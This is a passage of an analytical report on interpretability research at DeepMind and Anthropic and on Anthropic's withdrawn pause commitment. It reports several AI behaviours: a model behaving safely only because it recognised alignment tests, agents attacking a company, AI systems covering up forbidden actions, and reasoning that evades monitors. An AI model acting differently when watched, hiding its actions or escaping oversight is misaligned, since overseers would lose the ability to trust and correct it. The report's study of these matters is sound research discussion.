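80,000 Hours could not test by experiment whether it was right to concentrate on AI, so people mostly argued about forecasts. Researchers can sometimes test their choices directly. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested a method it had spent much of the previous year developing, found that a far simpler one worked better, and published the results along with its decision to cut back its work on the method.

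The team works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had defended 80,000 Hours for being honest about where its advice led.

### What the method was for

At any moment, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-classifying network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

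A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites the model's activity *x* as a weighted sum of them:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant. Researchers train the SAE to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping nearly all the weights *f* at zero. They hope each weight, called a latent, will represent one concept that a person can recognize. They don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal something nobody suspected.

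If SAEs had worked as well as people hoped, researchers could have translated any state of any model into readable parts. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of an AI model, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. Google DeepMind's team had named two main goals in an earlier progress update, both concerning SAEs.

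But nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so researchers instead measured how accurately an SAE reproduced the model's activity. The results were worse than they looked. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at one layer with an SAE's copy usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that people didn't know how to evaluate SAEs, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

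Readable latents do not prove success either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

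### The test

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive AI, they should already make it possible to do something otherwise difficult. The team chose a task that other people cared about and that it thought would suit SAEs.

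The researchers trained detectors to tell from a model's internal activity whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2, an open Google model, and 4,046 training prompts. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some harmful requests. They also disguised some innocent requests as harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen in training.

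The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. They expected the probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector that relied on a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

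The probe also did best on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training data. A detector using about twenty did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

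The team then checked whether its test of SAEs had been fair. Its SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so it trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. It also trained a probe on the SAE's copy of the model's activity, to see whether the copy had lost anything important.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
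| Score of a probe on the model's own activity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe uses the original SAE's copy | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with the SAE trained further on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 means the probe misranks about one pair in twenty, instead of about one in a thousand. The model's activity contained information about harmful intent that the SAE lost.

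### How much could it show?

SAEs did help in one way, because their latents showed the researchers that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A detector could therefore have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, and acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

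The team also could not tell why the SAEs had done worse. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could fail. By the end, the team was no longer sure of its original argument for expecting SAEs to do better.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also relied on disappointing results from other researchers who had used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and published their code. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways From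 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had repeatedly fooled them until they looked for a stronger method to compare against, and that "we really wanted SAEs to win". Their study is good evidence, but it isn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

Some results favored SAEs. Anthropic researchers had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse, using a technique that picks up evidence scattered through a prompt. DeepMind tried the technique and found little benefit, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. An advocate of SAEs could reasonably say that DeepMind had tested one task on one model. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise wrote that they could not rule out other uses.

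DeepMind made research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. But it kept them as a tool, continued to recommend them for exploratory work, and said it might return to the research if somebody solved their main problems. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, its second public collection of such tools. Anthropic used an SAE for exploratory work in April 2026, when it inspected its Claude Mythos Preview model. *White-Box Interpretability* lists some of the features it found, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

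According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, both Anthropic and DeepMind were using the simple method, probes, in their safeguards by January 2026. They used probes to detect misuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. This did not address the harder case of a model that learns to evade the probe.

People who doubt DeepMind's conclusion can do a lot to check it because Gemma and the original SAEs are public, although one of the test datasets was internal. MIRI, by contrast, asked people to take its word that its secret research had failed. DeepMind also named the simple alternative that SAEs had failed to beat. It published its prediction only after seeing the results, which is a weakness, though few researchers would invent a prediction that made them look wrong.

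It also helped that DeepMind had never promised to keep working on SAEs. Other researchers may have spent years on the method partly because leading teams favored it, and they had some reason to be annoyed. They could argue that the decision was mistaken, but not that DeepMind had broken its word, as people said of Anthropic when it withdrew its promise to pause.

### Giving up on complete understanding

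The same team made a bigger change on 1 December 2025, when it announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its old goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answered "Maybe?" and conceded that, strictly speaking, it was giving up.

Instead, the team would choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real problem. It would try the simplest methods first. Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of certain alignment tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern of activity in the model associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the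 pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs had not produced a better pattern, despite the effort spent on them.

The team also wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" by trying to make SAEs more accurate without testing what they were good for, and that it had learned little in the first six months about how promising they were.

The experiments support this second change less well than the first. The failure of one method doesn't show that complete understanding is impossible, and Google DeepMind said it could not rule out success with more time. Its decision also depended on the possibility that AGI would arrive within two to five years, which made slow research less attractive. 80,000 Hours had relied on the same kind of forecast, which tests on Gemma can't confirm or refute.

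One commenter objected to this part of the argument because he thought important science usually comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. DeepMind had already accepted that science might work this way, and reported that its own members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do. It wanted some of the field to continue such work but thought too many researchers already preferred it. It gave little evidence for this, and admitted it was hard to tell whether complete reverse-engineering in particular had too many researchers.

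*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, agreed with the general approach but complained that DeepMind had not explained how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. DeepMind had itself described this danger, using the example of a lie detector that catches an AI only when it openly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly in a test and miss any competent liar. DeepMind advised researchers to keep looking for such flaws in their own tests, but the reviewer wanted to know who should do this, when and how.

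### Anthropic's change

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better.

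Lindsey also gave reasons that had little to do with the old methods. Companies partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than a predecessor's. Anthropic also needed people to investigate incidents in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

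Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI's report is useful because it comes from a competitor, but only Anthropic knows how well its internal monitors work. The team also now spends much of its time investigating its employer's models and explaining their misbehavior to the public, which gives it less independence than basic research did. Lindsey did write, though, that the new tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

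*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model describes a pattern of activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the tool could produce the plausible nonsense that Méloux and colleagues warn about. The researchers therefore tested it on a practical task. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than with the alternatives. Kantamneni had earlier helped to show that SAEs failed such comparisons. The team also released its training code.

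Anthropic still does some basic research. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) addresses the problems that prevent people from reading a neural network like a computer program.

### Did they give up too soon?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the old goal, appeared on LessWrong four days after DeepMind's announcement and received a similar score, 168 points to the announcement's 151. A more radical challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that DeepMind was right to doubt SAEs, but that the field was wrong to give up hope of understanding networks.

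He and a colleague had found the circuit that first persuaded many people of superposition, and he now thinks they misread it. He argues that most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs have one main job and related ones that developed from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and don't need SAEs to untangle them.

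In preliminary checks of one open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of what he examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. His employer also has a stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that Altman had taken a particular interest in the work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. The percentages mainly measure how understandable neurons look to the people and tools examining them, and SAEs often looked understandable too. It would be more convincing if Cammarata's approach beat a linear probe on a practical task.

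## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause, and who objected?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with narrower commitments.

This report includes Anthropic alongside research institutes and careers advisers, even though it is a company valued at more than a trillion dollars, because it presents itself as a safety organization and asks people to judge it as one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes its purpose as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to copy them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Critics dispute this picture, and many of them cite the withdrawn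 promise.

### The promise of 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they might do, and listed the safeguards each level required. Some safeguards were meant to stop users from getting help with weapons, and others to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to meet the required standard.

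The person who shared *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* on the EA Forum called it big news and cheered Anthropic for "making good commitments". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and note that California, New York and the European Union built on them in their laws.

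Anthropic's promise had an exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own models, had become and press the US government to act. Because of this clause, Williams and Freund consider all the old commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic could also amend the policy.

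### What version 3.0 keeps and drops

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise; Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its competitors |
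| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must have safeguards in place | Anthropic promises to keep its current safeguards or better ones |
| Theft of weights by states | Anthropic must defend against it at a higher level of capability | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic promises work on security, monitoring and testing |
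| Future safeguards | Requirements for levels not yet reached | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | System cards for new models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and the riskiest internal ones |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If its case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the public interest.

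Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish their criticisms. But Anthropic must complete a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, and Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a report meets these conditions. Anthropic says that it is working towards wider review but that no well-established organizations do this kind of work yet.

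The two promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. In the first, Anthropic promises to delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Anthropic says it is preparing for a close race in which one competitor is careless, and neither promise covers that case.

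Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) left the company's reasoning about pauses unchanged but redefined the point at which AI counts as automating AI research. Either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

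### The company's reasons

Anthropic's official explanation is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting alone. Anthropic argues that if one company stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

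This argument holds only if a pause by Anthropic would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Williams and Freund think a pause might have persuaded others, because a company that gives up revenue out of fear is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and keeps developing its models.

Holden Karnofsky disagrees. He helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic had been in one since May 2025, when it turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to weapon-makers. More than nine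 months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused in such a zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky gave more weight to faults in the old policy. Staff understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next levels of capability, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. He knew of no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. The people who measured the danger were also under pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a line, because the company might have to stop if they found that it had. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

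A simpler explanation is money. Karnofsky nearly concedes part of this when he writes that declaring a model over the line could be "extremely damaging to the company", and that he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". In the LessWrong comments on his post, one reader was astonished that people could write so much about the decision without mentioning that Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, as was Karnofsky through his marriage to its president. That doesn't show that money decided the matter, and the explanations are hard to separate, since safeguards that take years to build are most expensive when competitors are close behind.

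### What had changed since 2023?

The problem of competition had been raised before Anthropic withdrew its promise. METR warned in its original post about responsible scaling policies that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it proposed an exception for that case. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that voluntary action by companies would not be enough and that the realistic answer to a large risk was regulation. Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out, a reviewer on LessWrong called the presentation of the company's 2023 announcement misleading and did not expect the company to pause while it got its safeguards ready.

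People at Anthropic disagree about what had changed to prompt the withdrawal. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had misjudged how favorable conditions for policy and coordination would be by now. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the main reason for the withdrawal was the policy's design. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of the policy that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones continued, "has not yet arisen".

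One commenter also questioned how much regulation was lacking. The European Union's code of practice already asks developers to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the commenter asked what kind of rule would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise.

The biggest change was probably that the promise would soon be hard to keep. In 2023 the higher danger levels were far enough away that Anthropic could make promises about them without defining the safeguards. By 2026 its leaders thought the company might reach them within two years. Karnofsky had also learned things that few people knew in 2023, especially how inconclusive the tests would be. These are good reasons to write a different policy, but the danger of pausing alone was already known when Anthropic made the promise, so it is a weak reason for withdrawing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, pointed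 out that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when conditions are unfavorable.

### A worse policy or a broken promise?

Most of the press described the change as a retreat. TIME wrote that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and the Wall Street Journal that it had dialled back its safety commitments. Semafor connected the decision to recent remarks by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the Journal's account was oversimplified but not wrong.

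People who knew the policy well argued about whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise and whether it had broken its word. Williams and Freund focused mainly on the first question. They disliked the new policy when they first read it, then came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred the third option, partly because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to understate how much danger it was adding. They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

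They still objected that other companies might weaken their promises without adding anything like the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that were within its power to keep, such as a minimum budget or staff for the goals in its roadmap.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for telling people in advance that it would not keep its promises, which he thought much better than breaking them silently later. But he wrote that people had relied on those promises, and that being honest about breaking them did not undo the consequences. It reminded him of how many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI, before it did so.

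Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the most specific account. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold the company to it. He said Karnofsky was an exception and had always described the policy to him as something weaker.

Habryka also quoted an old exchange in which Hubinger had scolded someone for writing that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Hubinger replied that he had said only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but someone who hears that a company "commits to pausing" at a line is unlikely to expect the company to move the line before reaching it.

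Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more, writing that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and said it deserved criticism. He accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety, though less than the talk of not pushing the frontier had. He still considered the new policy a substantial improvement, though he felt something like grief for the spirit of the old one.

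Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. It is reasonable to ask for those specifics. One LessWrong critic, for example, wrote that people had based career decisions on the promised pause but did not name any of them.

| | Was Anthropic right to drop the promise? | Did it break its word? |
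|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Yes | No, but it let people think the promise was firmer than it was |
| Thomas | Yes | He says it follows its published policies, but that staff oversold this one |
| Williams and Freund | On balance, yes | The promise was always conditional, but Anthropic did not correct people who thought otherwise |
| Habryka | Yes, because the old policy was unworkable | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | It was better than keeping up a pretence | Yes |
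| The LessWrong critic | No, the new policy is less safe | Yes |

Habryka's position shows how different the two complaints are. He wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he thought it would be odd for the company to stop just because of a badly written policy.

The complaint that Anthropic broke its promise is the better supported of the two. Anthropic had specified when it might lower its safeguards, and it did not claim that those circumstances had occurred. Instead, it used its general right to amend the policy. If that right covers the central promise, and Anthropic can use it as soon as the promise seems likely to constrain it, then outsiders could rely on the promise only for as long as Anthropic wanted to keep it.

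Whether the new policy is worse depends largely on what Anthropic does with it. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February and a redacted one in August, which fits its schedule. But the new policy may not match what the old one achieved. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because many departments had to cooperate on a goal the company had publicly set. He hopes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will be enough to keep people working towards the new goals. He compares the roadmap to trying for a personal best in a race, which makes him run faster than trying for a world record would.

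Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about how people should treat a company that revises its promises. Karnofsky wants them to judge each revision on its merits. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had known that people would consider any loosening dishonorable. Mowshowitz answers that the anger was what enforced the commitments, since nothing else penalized breaking them. Both incentives are real, because companies will make fewer promises if the public forgives no revisions, and their promises will mean little if it forgives all of them. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were already punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

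### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His essay appeared on 12 September, three days after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

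Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two require cooperation, some of which would need government support to be legal.

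Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, cautioned that other pressures were still pushing the companies to go faster.

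In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. It also adopted a small limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable.

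Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thought 85 was closer. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, whereas Amodei had written in September about what people could do with an extra year or two. The real delay would be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

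### Did Amodei reverse the February reasoning?

Amodei's support for a coordinated slowdown was in one respect consistent with Anthropic's position in February, when the company said that a lone pause would be harmful and that safety required action by everyone. Williams and Freund had argued at the time that this reasoning should lead Anthropic to push much harder for regulation, and Amodei was now doing so. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

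But the response to his essay casts some doubt on a claim Karnofsky made confidently in February. He wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's slowdown as an opportunity. In September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slowdown. Karnofsky had declined to name the companies he meant, so they may not be among those four, and a company can easily endorse a slowdown without slowing down. Still, political will turned out to be less fixed than Anthropic had assumed. A LessWrong commenter had made a similar point to Karnofsky in February, arguing that leading developers help to create political will and that Amodei should say loudly that a pause was possible and desirable. A month before version 3.0, Amodei (2026) had instead warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and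 criticized people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

Amodei wrote in September that he had not wanted a slowdown earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good answer to those who wanted a pause in 2023, but it does not explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, when it was already planning for models that could automate its own research. Amodei dates his change of mind to the few months before September, which would mean that Anthropic gave up its promise shortly before its chief executive decided that the industry was moving too fast.

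He has changed his mind about how fast AI should advance but has not restored the commitment to pause. The speed-up he described is close to the danger the old policy was meant to detect. "Drastically faster" doesn't necessarily mean twice as fast, so his essay doesn't show that Anthropic had reached the threshold in version 3.1. Even if it had, the new policy would not require the company to stop unless one of the conditions about competitors also held.

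### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement specifically cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

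In February, Anthropic announced the new policy, listed the differences from the old one, and let the man responsible defend it at length in public, so the word "quietly" is unfair. The charge about racing is harder to answer, because Amodei himself had written that AI was starting to improve itself at Anthropic and might advance beyond human control.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger in a company that thinks its own dominance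 is the greater good.

The range of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but the statement is poor evidence about the promise to pause. Verdon signed, but presumably not because he had hoped Anthropic would stop. Other signatories may have cared mainly about lobbying or the concentration of power, and the statement gave them no way to say which charge had persuaded them.

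After withdrawing the promise, Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Some investors may have preferred a company that was free to keep training.

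## Why do some organizations publish their mistakes while others revise quietly?

Anthropic listed the differences between its old and new policies when it withdrew its promise to pause. When 80,000 Hours became more wary of jobs at AI companies, it said so on the EA Forum but did not point out the change on its website. Neither organization called its earlier position a mistake.

Some organizations keep a permanent public record of their errors. The best known is GiveWell's mistakes page, and 80,000 Hours has a similar one called *Our mistakes*. Open Philanthropy labeled some of its blog posts "Notable Lessons". Each organization's own staff decide what to include, though GiveWell asks readers to suggest anything it has missed.

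| Record | What qualifies | How current it is | AI decisions covered in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's mistakes page | Preventable errors that may have affected decisions and led to changes, especially if they might put donors off | Updated November 2025 | None |
| 80,000 Hours' mistakes page | A selection from its own reviews, "not exhaustive" | In April 2026, the newest section covered 2021–2022 | Nothing on jobs at AI companies or the 2025 focus on AI |
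| Open Philanthropy's Notable Lessons | Important lessons and "judgment calls we're making" | The main posts on AI date from 2016 | Karnofsky's change of mind, but not the OpenAI grant |
| Anthropic's list of policy changes | Differences between two versions of its policy | February 2026, for version 3.0 | The withdrawn promise, as a change and not as a mistake |

These gaps mean different things. GiveWell tries to list errors it could have prevented, which leaves out reasonable bets that failed. By that rule, neither MIRI's failed research nor the OpenAI grant would necessarily belong on a mistakes page, even if everyone involved regretted them. 80,000 Hours' page ends before the changes that people argued about, so it doesn't show whether staff consider the earlier advice an error.

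Open Philanthropy never meant its "Notable Lessons" label to mark errors. Good Ventures' *Notable Lessons from the Open Philanthropy Project* presented an early version of the collection, updated in August 2015, as an introduction for new readers. Most of the later collection explains how the funder thinks about giving. Karnofsky's essay on his three changes of mind is the closest to an admission of error. He thought such essays were useful because the funder relied heavily on the judgement of individual staff. Coefficient Giving now files posts from that period under "Reflections".

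### What the entries reveal

One of GiveWell's entries concerns December 2007, when its founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted it in blog comments without disclosing that they worked there. In some comments and emails they deliberately hid who they were. GiveWell apologized publicly, wrote to all its donors, and published the penalties its board imposed, along with a recording of the board meeting.

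GiveWell also updates old entries on its list of mistakes. It has admitted since 2018 that it fails to publish all its research, and in November 2025 it added that 22 grant pages were still unpublished more than three months after approval. In March 2019 GiveWell described staff diversity as an "ongoing" problem. The current heading dates the failure to 2007–2014, although the text below it still calls diversity an area to improve. This quiet revision is fairly harmless because GiveWell keeps old copies of the list, so readers can trace the change.

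80,000 Hours' most relevant entry is about giving the wrong impression of its views on AI. In early 2020 a staff member asked several committed readers how highly they thought it valued careers in AI, compared with other work on the long-term future. Their answers were two to five times too high. Staff decided against a blog post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because an earlier post of that kind, about taking a well-paid job in order to donate, had made a much stronger impression than they intended. They gave other careers more prominence instead. By July 2022 they thought their recent articles had probably understated the importance of AI, so this quieter correction may also have gone too far. Less than three years later, 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus.

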